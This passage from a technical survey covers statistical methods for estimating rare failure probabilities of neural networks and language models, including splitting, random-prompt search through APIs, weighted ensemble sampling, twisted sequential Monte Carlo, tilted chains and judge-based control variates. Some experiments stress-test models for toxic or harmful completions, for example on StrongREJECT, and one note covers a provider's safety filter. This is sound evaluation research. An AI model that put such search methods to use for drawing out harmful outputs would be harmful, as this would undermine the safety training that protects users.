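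The CIFAR-100 test used a network with about two million parameters and only 300 samples per level, because memory was limited. An estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with an hour for 5 million plain samples. By the ideal formula, 300 samples give a relative error of about 50% for a probability of 10⁻⁸, which is accurate enough to tell one order of magnitude from the next.

The share of samples kept at each level also affected accuracy. Keeping more reduces the variance in theory, but in practice keeping a quarter or a half biased the estimates unless the chains were long. Keeping a half takes more than three times as many levels as keeping a tenth, so small errors in the moves can build up over more levels. Webb and colleagues chose to keep a tenth.

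In their last experiment, they followed an MNIST classifier through training meant to make it robust to alterations of up to 0.1. They set the floor at e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹. For a probability that small, the ideal formula gives a relative error of about 31% with 10,000 samples per level. But this figure assumes perfect moves at more than a hundred levels, and no independent method could check it. In the collision test, comparisons with plain sampling were accurate only down to about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

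The experiment is more informative about changes during training. The classifier became more robust to alterations of up to 0.2 as training went on, but its robustness to alterations of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data. The training method also provides certificates, which prove for some pictures that no alteration within the limit changes the label. Splitting ran within the available memory, but computing certificates for 0.2 and 0.3 did not, nor did computing them for 0.1 early in training.

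Where both methods ran, the certified share was a lower bound on the share of truly robust pictures, because the certifying method can be too conservative to certify every robust picture. The share of pictures whose estimate reached the floor was an upper bound, because some of them may have failing alterations of very low probability, or the samples may have missed part of the failure region.

Researchers have also used a smoother relative of splitting to test driving systems. In splitting, a sample just below the level is discarded like any other, so the level itself gives the chain no direction to move in. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace this hard barrier with a penalty. They multiply the target density of each sample by

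exp(−β × shortfall)

where the shortfall is the distance between the sample's score and the failure threshold, and is zero for failures. At β = 0 this leaves the target distribution unchanged. As β rises from stage to stage, only failures and near-failures keep much of their probability. The penalty has a gradient, so the random walk can follow the gradient of the safety score towards failure, if the simulator can supply one.

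With a smooth penalty there are no survivors to count, so Sinha and colleagues estimate each factor of the product by comparing samples from neighbouring stages. They first use a neural network to transform the two sets of samples so that they overlap more. They report better results than competing methods on rocket design, on a comparison of two learned driving systems and on a formally verified system under changed conditions.

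### Random prompts for models behind an API

Splitting needs small moves, but small moves between prompts are hard to define. RareTrap, a method from September 2026, makes them in a space of 200 numbers and translates the result into text. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a second language model, the surrogate, for the translation. They need only its embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens:

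1. Draw 200 independent standard normal numbers.
2. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, rotate this list of numbers by a rotation specific to that position, and convert the result into a point in the surrogate's embedding space. The conversion takes the average and the spread of the real embeddings into account.
3. At each position, choose the token whose embedding is nearest to the point.
4. Turn the 40 tokens into text and send it to the model under test.

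The rotations are random but stay fixed throughout an evaluation, so the same 200 numbers always give the same prompt. The tester only has to send prompts and read the answers, and doesn't need access to the model's logits or activations.

Eshra and colleagues looked for two kinds of failure that waste computing power. In over-generation, the answer reaches 20,000 tokens. In degenerate repetition, nearly all the short word sequences in the answer are repeats. The natural score for the first is the length of the answer, and for the second it is a measure of repetition between 0 and 1.

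They first send 200 prompts. If at least 20 of the answers are failures, they report the plain estimate and stop. Otherwise they raise the number of prompts to 1,000 and begin splitting. The 100 best prompts each start a chain of nine moves, so every further level takes 900 new answers. Nine moves is far fewer than the hundreds of steps per copy that Webb and colleagues used, but it leaves the samples much more dependent on one another.

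They ran 42 evaluations, of which 40 covered ten open-weight models with two surrogates and two kinds of failure. In 16 of the 40, failures were so common that no splitting was necessary. These are the estimated probabilities of over-generation for eight of the models:

| Model under test | Its own embeddings as surrogate | Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
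| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

The percentages are high because the prompts are meaningless strings of characters from several writing systems. Many models generated attempts to decipher them and did not stop. One answer from gpt-oss-20b contained the sentence "Wait, I'm stuck", then continued in the same loop for another 19,000 tokens.

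The remaining evaluations tested two commercial models through an API, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 1.3%, based on 1,900 answers. In nearly all the answers that reached this limit, hidden reasoning used every token and the user would have received no text. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the estimate was 0.034%, based on 3,700 answers. At medium effort, with a smaller limit of 6,000 tokens, it was 0.023%.

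Splitting made much more difference for Sonnet than for GPT-5.4. We would expect about one failure among 3,700 plain answers from Sonnet at high effort, but 25 among 1,900 from GPT-5.4, which is enough to estimate the failure rate with a relative error of about 20%.

Part of the difference between the two models comes from the provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Sonnet. If blocked prompts never count as failures, the failure rate among the prompts that got through was nearly four times the reported rate. Testers should include the filter when measuring the service as users experience it and exclude it when comparing the models themselves.

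### What the prompt distribution contributes

In the table above, changing the surrogate changes the estimate for Nemotron Nano by a factor of 59. Neither surrogate gives consistently higher estimates, and the ranking of the models changes too. Nemotron fails far more often than Mistral on one set of prompts and far less often on the other.

The surrogate is only one part of the translation. When Eshra and colleagues kept Nemotron's own embeddings but ignored their average and spread, 95% of answers had at most 843 tokens. With the usual translation, more than half reached the limit of about 20,000 tokens. For Qwen3-14B, lengthening the prompts from 20 to 80 positions lowered the estimate from 1% to 0.086%.

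Each translation defines a different target distribution and therefore a different failure probability, so none of this is an error in the splitting. Eshra and colleagues say this too, and they present their figures as comparisons under a common set of prompts, not as rates that users would experience. Their comparisons between models hold only for the surrogate, prompt length and dimension they used.

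To check the accuracy of the estimates under a given translation, Eshra and colleagues ran RareTrap five times in four of the settings and compared the results with plain sampling. The averages all fell within the 95% confidence intervals. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks covered.

The main results have no error bars. If the samples were independent, 1,000 per level would give a relative error of about 17% for Sonnet. The actual error is probably larger, judging by a further experiment with higher token limits. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, Nemotron's estimate rose from 0.93% at 20,000 tokens to 1.5% at 100,000. Qwen3-14B's rose from 0.39% at 20,000 tokens to 0.76% at 32,768. Any answer that reaches the higher limit has also reached the lower one, so the true probability can't rise with the limit. Independent samples would seldom produce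 gaps this large. The gaps could also have arisen because the later runs used newly drawn rotations, and so different prompts.

Ties are another source of error. In one run on Qwen3-14B with 100 numbers instead of 200, the first two levels were both 275 tokens. When a level does not rise, all the current samples already reach it, but the formula still multiplies the estimate by a tenth, so the result would be ten times too low. Eshra and colleagues give no estimate for that run and say their method does not yet correct for ties.

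### Splitting on activations

A tester with access to a model's activations does not need to translate numbers into text. Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), from July 2026, works with the model's final activations, as QLD does, but moves samples through the space of these activations instead of recombining them. Parulekar and Liu developed it for Wu and Hilton's benchmark of rare next tokens.

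The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, much like the score for image classifiers. Computing it takes only the last operations of the model, so a step is far cheaper than a full run. But the random walk also needs to know how probable each activation is, and nobody has a formula for that. Parulekar and Liu therefore fit a distribution to activations from ordinary prompts:

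1. Run the model on 65,536 random prompts and record the final activations.
2. Whiten their 512 components, as QLD does.
3. Model each component as an independent draw from a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal.
4. Start with 2,000 of the recorded activations and apply splitting. At each level, discard the lowest 60% and give each copy 900 steps.

Each step follows the rule

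u′ = u + h∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ

where u is the current activation, π is the fitted density, h sets the size of the step and ξ is standard normal noise. The gradient term pulls the sample towards activations that are common under the fitted distribution. It doesn't point towards the target token, despite what the name of the method might suggest. Progress towards failure comes only from the rising levels, because the algorithm rejects any step that falls below the current one. The Metropolis–Hastings rule decides on the remaining steps.

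The gradient makes the walk more efficient. In tuning runs, an ordinary random walk had about twice the loss, even with twice as many steps.

### The tail of a fitted distribution

GA-AMLS estimates the probability that an activation drawn from the fitted distribution would produce the target token, while the quantity in the benchmark is the probability that a random prompt would. The two are equal only if the fitted distribution is accurate in the region that produces the token, and few or none of the recorded activations come from that region. Some of the activations that the walk reaches may not correspond to any prompt.

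The choice of tail strongly affects how often extreme values occur. A standard normal variable exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws, while a Student-t variable with 5 degrees of freedom, the setting Parulekar and Liu chose, does so about once in 1,100. The Student-t distribution gets closer to the normal as the degrees of freedom increase.

They tested this choice on twelve target tokens with random hexadecimal prompts, the hardest of the eight input distributions, and counted the estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. They found none with 3 degrees of freedom, one with 5, six with 10 and eleven with a normal distribution. The choice made much less difference on two other input distributions. So no single setting is right for every kind of prompt, and a tester who does not know the true values would have difficulty choosing one.

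Assuming independent components also causes errors. The one severe underestimate at 5 degrees of freedom disappeared with a version of the Student-t distribution in which extreme values tend to occur together. QLD also relies on independence but tends to overestimate.

Repeating the run doesn't reveal these errors. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times on each of 264 tokens. The five estimates for a token typically agreed to within about 25%, while the errors for different tokens varied by factors of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the setting. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance in the errors. The random walks also seemed to mix well, so longer chains probably wouldn't have helped.

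### Two rankings from the same estimates

Whether GA-AMLS is better than QLD depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. These are the average losses on the benchmark (lower is better). An α of 1.5 treats the two errors about equally, and an α of 2 penalizes underestimates more.

| Method and loss | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | 17 | 51 | 28 |
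| QLD, α = 1.5 | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS, α = 2 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,500 |
| QLD, α = 2 | 8 | 2,000 | 860 |

GA-AMLS has the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of input distribution and model when α = 1.5, but in none when α = 2.

The estimates are the same in both comparisons. GA-AMLS's estimates are centred closer to the truth than QLD's but are more scattered, and a few are far too low. With α = 2, and ignoring the small correction that keeps the loss finite at zero, an estimate a thousand times too low has a loss of 992, while one a thousand times too high has a loss of 5.9. A few severe underestimates can therefore outweigh hundreds of good estimates, whereas QLD tends to overestimate, which adds little to its loss.

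Even with α = 1.5, GA-AMLS has an advantage only on the rarer tokens. On the two- and four-layer models, QLD did better on tokens with probabilities above about 5 in 10 million. When Parulekar and Liu removed the rarest tokens, whose reference values are the least reliable, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model, and they do not claim that it is better in all cases.

GA-AMLS is also slow. It took about 408 seconds per token on the two-layer model, roughly 300 times as long as QLD and three to six times as long as the two importance samplers. Like QLD, it doesn't produce a failing prompt that the tester can check.

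## Splitting and tilted sampling over generated text

When the input is random, splitting has to change each copy slightly so that the copies differ. Generated text doesn't need this step, because random sampling makes copies of a half-written answer diverge as the model finishes them. A tester can therefore pause a batch of answers partway, copy the prefixes (the parts written so far) that seem likely to lead to a failure, drop some of the others, and let the model continue.

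The estimate stays correct on average if each prefix carries a share of the total probability and its copies divide that share. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 prefixes look dangerous, and each prefix has a share of 0.001. If the tester turns the 10 into 500 copies, each copy gets 0.01/500, or 0.00002. The tester cuts the other 990 to 500, each with a share of 0.00198. The shares still add up to 1, and the estimated failure probability is the total share of the finished answers that fail.

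### The ideal score of a prefix

The best guide to which prefixes deserve copies is the probability that the model, continuing from a given prefix, produces a failure. Call this ideal score ψ. For the empty prefix it is p, and for a finished text it is 1 or 0. In between, it is the average of its own values one token later:

ψ(prefix) = Σ P(next token given prefix) × ψ(prefix + next token)

Computing it exactly would require a sum over every possible continuation, so testers have to approximate it.

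An example with three tokens shows how much the approximation matters. Each token is A with probability 0.1, regardless of what came before, and the text fails only if it is AAA, so the failure probability is 0.001. The ideal score is 0.01 after A, 0.1 after AA, and 0 once any other token has appeared. The tester pauses after the first and second tokens, sorts the prefixes into two groups, and gives each group half of the copies.

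With the ideal score, one group contains the prefixes that are all A so far. Sampling an A at the first token adds a relative variance of (1 − 0.1)/0.1 = 9 per text. Each of the other two tokens adds 18, because only half of the texts can still fail. The total is 45, compared with 999 for plain sampling.

A worse score might look only at the latest token. After two tokens, it would group AA with texts like BA, which end in A but can no longer fail and are nine times as common. These are the results for large batches:

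| How the tester groups prefixes | Relative variance per text | Texts for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| By the ideal score | 45 | 4,500 |
| By the latest token | 225 | 22,500 |
| No groups (plain sampling) | 999 | 99,900 |
| At random | 1,107 | 110,700 |

Grouping prefixes at random is slightly worse than not grouping them at all, because copying and dropping prefixes adds noise. The score's numerical values don't matter here, so a score a hundred times too high everywhere would produce the same groups as the ideal one.

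### Weighted ensemble sampling

Huber and Kim introduced weighted ensemble sampling in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. Liu and colleagues brought it to language models in October 2026. The original model writes every token, so there is no proposal to design or train:

1. Start N empty texts, each with a share of 1/N.
2. Let the model extend every text to the next checkpoint, a fixed number of tokens further on.
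3. Sort the prefixes into bins.
4. Give every occupied bin about the same number of copies. Draw the copies at random in proportion to the prefixes' shares, and divide the bin's total share equally among them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the texts are complete, then add up the shares of those that fail.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins, even if the tester changes the rule between checkpoints. The bins affect only the variance, which for large N is approximately

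(1/N) × Σ (π²/α)(U + V)

The sum is over every bin at every checkpoint before the end, including the start. π is the probability that the model writes a prefix in the bin, and α is the fraction of the copies that the bin receives. V is the variance of the ideal score within the bin, and U is the average variance that the next stretch of text adds to it. The figures in the table above come from this formula. When the sum is below p(1 − p), the method needs fewer samples than plain sampling, by a factor of p(1 − p) divided by the sum.

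When the M bins hold equal numbers of copies, no text can have much more than M/N of the total weight, so a single text can't dominate the estimate as much as one enormous weight can in importance sampling.

For the early checkpoints, Liu and colleagues cluster prefixes with similar internal model activations and treat each cluster as a bin. They don't bin these prefixes by the judge's score because the judge measures how harmful a text already is, and an answer that will turn harmful may contain nothing objectionable in its first few words. The activations may hold information about where the text is heading. Clustering ensures that the model continues unusual kinds of prefix as often as common ones, but it doesn't identify which clusters are dangerous. At later checkpoints, they bin by the judge's score.

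### Gains on toxic stories and harmful requests

In the main test, TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, continued a story about a girl who finds a huge cabinet in her living room. A continuation counted as a failure if a toxicity classifier scored it above a threshold. Liu and colleagues report results over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. They also ran twisted sequential Monte Carlo, described below, and Angell and colleagues' steering method.

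| Method | Mean estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation of one run (× 10⁻⁵) | Runs that returned zero | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, activations then judge | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Weighted ensemble, judge only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 0.47 |
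| Activation steering | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 0.63 |

(Liu and colleagues give no gain for the last two methods. These values follow from the standard deviations by the same calculation.)

The best version needs about half as many samples as plain sampling, which is a small gain for a failure probability of about one in 80,000. Two other versions that began with activations had gains of 2.02 and 1.01. Even in the best version, the standard deviation of a single run is larger than the estimate. The gains are uncertain because a few very high estimates can determine the standard deviation over 40 runs.

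Binning by the judge's score alone did worse than plain sampling, even though 97.3% of its final texts were failures. Most of these texts probably descended from a few early prefixes, so they would amount to only a few independent failures. The random bins did even worse, as in the three-token example, and more checkpoints would increase the loss.

The reference value for this prompt is 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, from about a million plain samples. That corresponds to 13 failures, so the reference has a relative error of about 28%. Liu and colleagues emphasize that their best versions came within 1% to 4% of this value, but the reference is too uncertain to confirm that accuracy.

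They also tested harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for attempts to get past a model's safety training, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each run used 1,024 samples. These are the results of the activation-based version for Llama, with the standard deviation that plain sampling would have with the same number of answers:

| Type of request | Rate in 10,000 plain answers | Weighted ensemble, mean of five runs | Its standard deviation | Standard deviation of plain sampling |
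|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 0.52 points | 0.50 points |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 0.76 points | 0.60 points |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.07 points | 0.16 points |

On the first two rows, weighted ensemble was no more precise than plain sampling. It was more precise on the third, where failures were rarest, although five runs give only a rough standard deviation. It was more accurate than the two proposal-based methods on all three. But failures this common don't need a special method, and we can't infer from these results how weighted ensemble would perform on a large model that fails once in a million answers.

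Weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the run. On another story prompt, Liu and colleagues estimated the probability of a toxicity score of at least 5, then lowered the threshold to 3 and reused the same samples. The lower threshold raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The two proposal-based methods gave estimates about 60% too low, while the activation-based versions of weighted ensemble were within 2% of the reference.

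Liu and colleagues explain this by noting that an ideal proposal for the old definition never produces the newly added failures. Real proposals seldom give a text zero probability, but one fitted to very toxic stories may produce mildly toxic ones so rarely that most runs miss a large part of the new failure region.

### Learning the prefix score

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a network to approximate the ideal score. Sequential Monte Carlo is a general name for methods that extend, weight and copy a set of partial samples. The learned score is called a twist, and it can serve two purposes. It can decide which prefixes to copy, and it can also change how the model chooses the next token:

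Q(next token) is proportional to P(next token) × ψ(prefix + next token)

To use this proposal, the tester needs the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens and a network that scores all of them at once. After each token, the text gets the weight

[P(next token)/Q(next token)] × [ψ(new prefix)/ψ(old prefix)]

For the last token, the judge's verdict replaces ψ(new prefix). The program copies texts in proportion to these weights, and the estimate is the product of each step's average weight. When the weights along one text are multiplied, each twist appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so the twists cancel, leaving only the verdict. The estimate is therefore unbiased however poor the twist is, as long as the proposal can produce every failure.

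In the three-token example, the ideal twist makes the proposal sample A every time, so a single text gives exactly 0.001. Now suppose a learned twist is imperfect and assigns A only nine times the value of any other token. The proposal then samples A half of the time and produces AAA in one text out of eight, with a weight of 0.008. Even without copying any prefixes, the relative variance is 7, much lower than the 45 from splitting with the ideal score.

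If the twist instead favours the other tokens by a factor of nine, the proposal generates AAA only once in about 551,000 texts, and the relative variance is also about 551,000. With weighted ensemble, random bins raised the relative variance only from 999 to 1,107. A learned proposal can save far more samples than weighted ensemble, but a badly trained one can also increase the variance far more.

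Zhao and colleagues train the twist contrastively, teaching the network to distinguish prefixes of the desired texts from other prefixes. When failures are rare, the network has few desired texts to learn from. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that learning becomes difficult when the desired outputs are unlikely under the original model. They therefore retrain the model repeatedly on outputs closer to the target, so that the next round of twist training has more to learn from. In August 2026, Liu and three of his co-authors published another variant, adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo, designed for rare events. Liu and colleagues class it with the proposal-based methods but leave it out of their main comparisons.

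A twist can also look accurate in training and still be useless for choosing prefixes. If some prompts are much more likely to cause failures than others, a network can predict failures fairly well from the prompt alone, but that doesn't help choose among prefixes that all continue the same prompt. *LatticeSMC* (2026), which deals with models that generate music and dance, therefore tests twists within each batch by continuing every prefix 16 times and comparing the average outcomes with the twist's predictions. For rare failures, all 16 continuations would usually be harmless, so the same test would need many more.

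Zhao and colleagues offer a different check, which bounds the logarithm of the estimated quantity from above and below. For a failure probability p, the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is on average at most ln p, which gives the lower bound. A related calculation gives an upper bound if the tester also has a failing text sampled exactly from the original model's distribution of failing texts. A wide gap can indicate that the sampler produces some kinds of failure too rarely. But obtaining an exact failing text by plain sampling takes about 1/p attempts, so the check is hardest to run when failures are rare.

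Most of Zhao and colleagues' applications generate particular kinds of text, including undesirable text, rather than measure how rare it is. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) introduces RePULSe, which uses learned proposals to keep finding bad outputs while a model is in training, so that the training can make them less likely.

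### Random walks over whole texts

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) scores only complete texts, not prefixes. It multiplies the model's probability for each text by exp(t × S), where S is the text's score and t, the tilt, sets how strongly the new distribution favours high scores. A negative tilt favours low scores. The proposal centred at 4 in the normal example is also a tilted distribution, obtained by multiplying the bell curve by exp(4x) and rescaling.

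For text, they reach the tilted distribution by Markov chain Monte Carlo. Each step cuts the current text at a random position and has the original model write a new ending. If the new text is the same length, the walk accepts it with probability

min(1, exp(t × (new score − old score)))

At a tilt of 0.1, for example, the walk always accepts a text with a higher score, and accepts one that scores 10 points lower 37% of the time. The model's probabilities cancel out of this rule, so the tester needs only the texts.

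As in MHIS, the weights depend on the constant Z by which each tilted distribution was rescaled. In the normal example it is exactly e⁸, but for text it is unknown. Dorman and colleagues estimate the constants with the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, or MBAR, a method from computational chemistry. It pools the samples from all tilts and gives each text the weight

1 / Σ aⱼ exp(tⱼS)/Zⱼ

where aⱼ is the fraction of the samples that came from tilt j. Each Zⱼ is in turn the weighted average of exp(tⱼS) over the pooled samples. The weights depend on the constants and the constants on the weights, so the program solves for both together. Ordinary samples, which have a tilt of zero and a constant of exactly 1, fix the overall scale.

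This works only if neighbouring tilts produce overlapping ranges of scores, because otherwise the data can't determine the ratio of their constants. Dorman and colleagues require an overlap of at least 0.03, which roughly means that a text drawn at one tilt has a 3% chance of belonging to the next.

### Unreadable children's stories

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, whose training should make hard-to-read text rare. The model wrote 100 tokens after the opening "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc". They scored each text with the automated readability index, which estimates the reading age a text requires from its average word and sentence length. They capped the score at 15, slightly above university level, because texts with extreme scores slowed the walk.

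They used ten tilts of increasing strength in each direction and started each where the previous one had ended. This took about 8 million completions. Each step rewrites half a text on average, so the total was about 400 million tokens, roughly the same as for the 4.2 million plain completions they generated for comparison. They discarded the first tenth of each chain and any tilt at which parallel chains failed to agree.

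The plain samples stayed within the range of scores in the model's training data. The tilted samples went well beyond it and gave estimates orders of magnitude smaller. On four other prompts, the tilted samples also reached further, except for the low scores on one prompt.

Many of the texts with the highest scores were full of repetition rather than sophisticated prose. In one, a character's name began "Trurururu" and went on for dozens more syllables. A string without spaces counts as one very long word, which raises the score. The model also gave many of these texts a high probability, so the experiment revealed a flaw in the model as well as measuring how rare such texts are.

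Dorman and colleagues computed 96% confidence intervals by repeatedly selecting chains at random and redoing the whole analysis. In the tails, the intervals were much narrower relative to the estimates than those from plain sampling. But doubling the length of the chains changed some tail estimates by nearly their full value. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. They also recommend longer chains over more chains, because more chains don't remove the bias of short ones.

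The chains were slow partly because they seldom changed the beginning of a text. A cut near the beginning discards nearly everything that made the score extreme, so the chain usually rejects the new text. Rarely changing the beginning could be a serious problem for harmful requests, where the first few words may decide whether the model refuses. At strong tilts, some chains also got stuck on one repetitive text. Dorman and colleagues suggest several remedies but did not test them. Weakly and strongly tilted chains could exchange texts, a model that can rewrite the middle of a text could propose the changes, or a model fine-tuned to produce extreme scores could write new endings that the chain accepts more often.

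### Training, access and judge calls

| Method | Training | Access to the model | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, judge only | None | Continuing a partial text | One per text at every checkpoint |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then judge | None | Internal activations | One per text at each later checkpoint |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | A network that scores prefixes | Probabilities of all next tokens | One per finished text, plus those for training |
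| Tilted chains with MBAR | None | Continuing a partial text | One per step of each chain |

An outside tester could use the first and last methods through an API that lets them supply the beginning of the model's answer. Tilted chains also need a score with many possible values. A yes-or-no judgment can't guide the chain gradually toward failures, so Dorman and colleagues suggest a substitute score, such as the number of suspicious words.

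The number of judge calls may determine whether these methods save any compute. Readability is calculated with a simple formula, so scoring 8 million texts took little compute, but the same experiment with a language model as the judge would require 8 million model evaluations. Similarly, weighted ensemble with 1,000 texts and judge scores at 20 checkpoints uses 20,000 judge calls, enough to evaluate 20,000 answers sampled the ordinary way. If judging an answer takes much more compute than writing it, the method has to reduce the number of samples about twentyfold to match the compute of ordinary sampling.

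## Control variates

Importance sampling and splitting reduce the number of runs needed by changing which cases the tester samples or copies. With control variates, the tester keeps the same sampling method but also records, for each case, a second quantity that is related to failure and has a known average, and uses it to correct the estimate.

Suppose we draw 100,000 values of a standard normal variable Z to estimate how often it exceeds 4. We know that about 135 of them should exceed 3. If 150 do, the sample contains too many large values. The share above 4 is probably too high as well, so we should lower our estimate a little.

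### How much variance a control removes

Let F be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, let C be the second quantity, called the control, and let c be its known mean. For each case the tester records

F − k(C − c)

where k is a constant. Since C − c averages zero, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed k. The variance of one recorded value is

Var(F) − 2k Cov(F, C) + k² Var(C)

where the covariance, Cov(F, C), measures how strongly F and C vary together. The variance is smallest when k = Cov(F, C)/Var(C), and its value is then

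(1 − ρ²) Var(F)

Here ρ is the correlation between F and C. A control with a correlation of 0.9 or −0.9 removes 81% of the variance.

When the control's mean is unknown, the tester can estimate it from additional cases if the control takes little compute. With n cases that have both F and C, and N more that have only C, the share of variance removed falls from ρ² to ρ²N/(N + n). If N is nine times n, the tester still gets 90% of the reduction that a known mean would give. *Ensemble approximate control variate estimators* (2021) combines controls of this kind with importance sampling to estimate failure probabilities in engineering.

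### Why rare failures are hard

An obvious control for a rare failure is a broader event that includes it, such as Z above 3 for Z above 4. If the broader event has probability b, then

ρ² = p(1 − b) / [b(1 − p)]

For small probabilities this is nearly p/b, the share of the broader event that consists of failures. The control helps only if most of the cases it flags are failures:

| Control | Its probability | Variance removed | Draws for 10% relative error |
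|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.2 million |
| Z above 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 2% | 3.1 million |
| Z above 3.5 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ | 14% | 2.7 million |
| Z above 3.9 | 4.81 × 10⁻⁵ | 66% | 1.1 million |
| Z above 3.99 | 3.30 × 10⁻⁵ | 96% | 130,000 |

For control variates to need only 450 draws, as importance sampling does, the control would have to be roughly the event "Z above 3.99997". Anyone who knew that event's probability would already know the answer to within 0.02%.

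The same limit applies to controls that take many values. For small p, the largest fraction of the variance that any function of the control can remove is about the average, over all failures, of the probability of failure given the control's value. If the cases that fail had, on average, a 1% chance of failing given their control values, the control can remove only about 1% of the variance.

### Cheap judges as controls

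When people decide whether an answer is a failure, labeling the answers often takes more time and money than generating them. A language model can label them more cheaply, but its labels may be biased. They can still serve as a control variate if the model labels every answer and people label a random subset. The estimate then uses the human labels to correct the model's bias and the model's labels to reduce the variance.

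Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, applied this to win rates, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one model's answer to another's. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of such comparisons, using GPT-4 as the judge reduced the number of human labels needed by 12.2% on average. A much smaller judge with 8 billion parameters reduced it by 8.3%, and by 24.8% after training on human labels for other models. On a second benchmark, MT-Bench, the largest average reduction was 12.6%. They estimated k from the same labels as the win rate, which biases the estimate, but they found the bias negligible.

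Zhou and colleagues also replaced the human labellers with GPT-4 and used a 2-billion-parameter model as the control variate. This saved 22.8% of the GPT-4 judgments on Chatbot Arena. A tester whose main expense is calls to a large judge model could do the same.

These savings are for averages, and win rates are usually far from 0 or 1. For rare failures, ρ² is roughly the share of failures that the judge catches multiplied by the share of its alarms that are correct. Take a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. Even with unlimited free verdicts from this judge, the saving in human labels disappears as failures become rare:

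| Failure rate | Variance removed | Human labels for 10% relative error, without the judge | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 900 | 180 |
| 1% | 42% | 9,900 | 5,700 |
| 0.1% | 7% | 99,900 | 92,600 |
| 0.001% | 0.08% | 10 million | 9.99 million |

In the last row, the judge raises about 1,100 false alarms for every failure it catches.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a bound for judges that give yes-or-no verdicts. If the judge errs at least as often as the model fails, an unbiased method that uses a random subset of true labels can at most halve the number of labels needed. If the judge errs ε times as often as the model fails, with ε below 1, the number can fall by at most a factor of 2/ε. For a model that fails once in 100,000 answers, a tenfold reduction would therefore require a judge that errs at most once in 500,000.

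High agreement between the judge and human labellers doesn't guarantee that fewer human labels will be needed. Suppose the model fails once in 100,000 answers, and the judge flags one answer in 100,000 at random. The judge and labellers agree on 99.998% of answers and the judge has no overall bias, yet its verdicts contain no information about which answers fail. In experiments on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Dorner and colleagues found that yes-or-no verdicts could at best reduce the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat.

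The choice of k matters more as failures become rarer. Prediction-powered inference, a popular method, originally fixed k at 1. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the variance of several such corrections. In the last row of the table, setting k to 1 would make the variance about 990 times higher than ignoring the judge, because the noise from false alarms far outweighs that from true failures. The older Rogan–Gladen correction, which adjusts the judge's alarm rate for its estimated error rates, would make it about 1,250 times higher. The paper also shows that, for yes-or-no labels, prediction-powered inference with the best k has the lowest variance attainable in large samples.

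*Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to use the same corrected estimate to test whether a model's failure rate is below a required threshold. The estimate's variance carries over to the test, so using the judge would save few labels when the threshold is very low.

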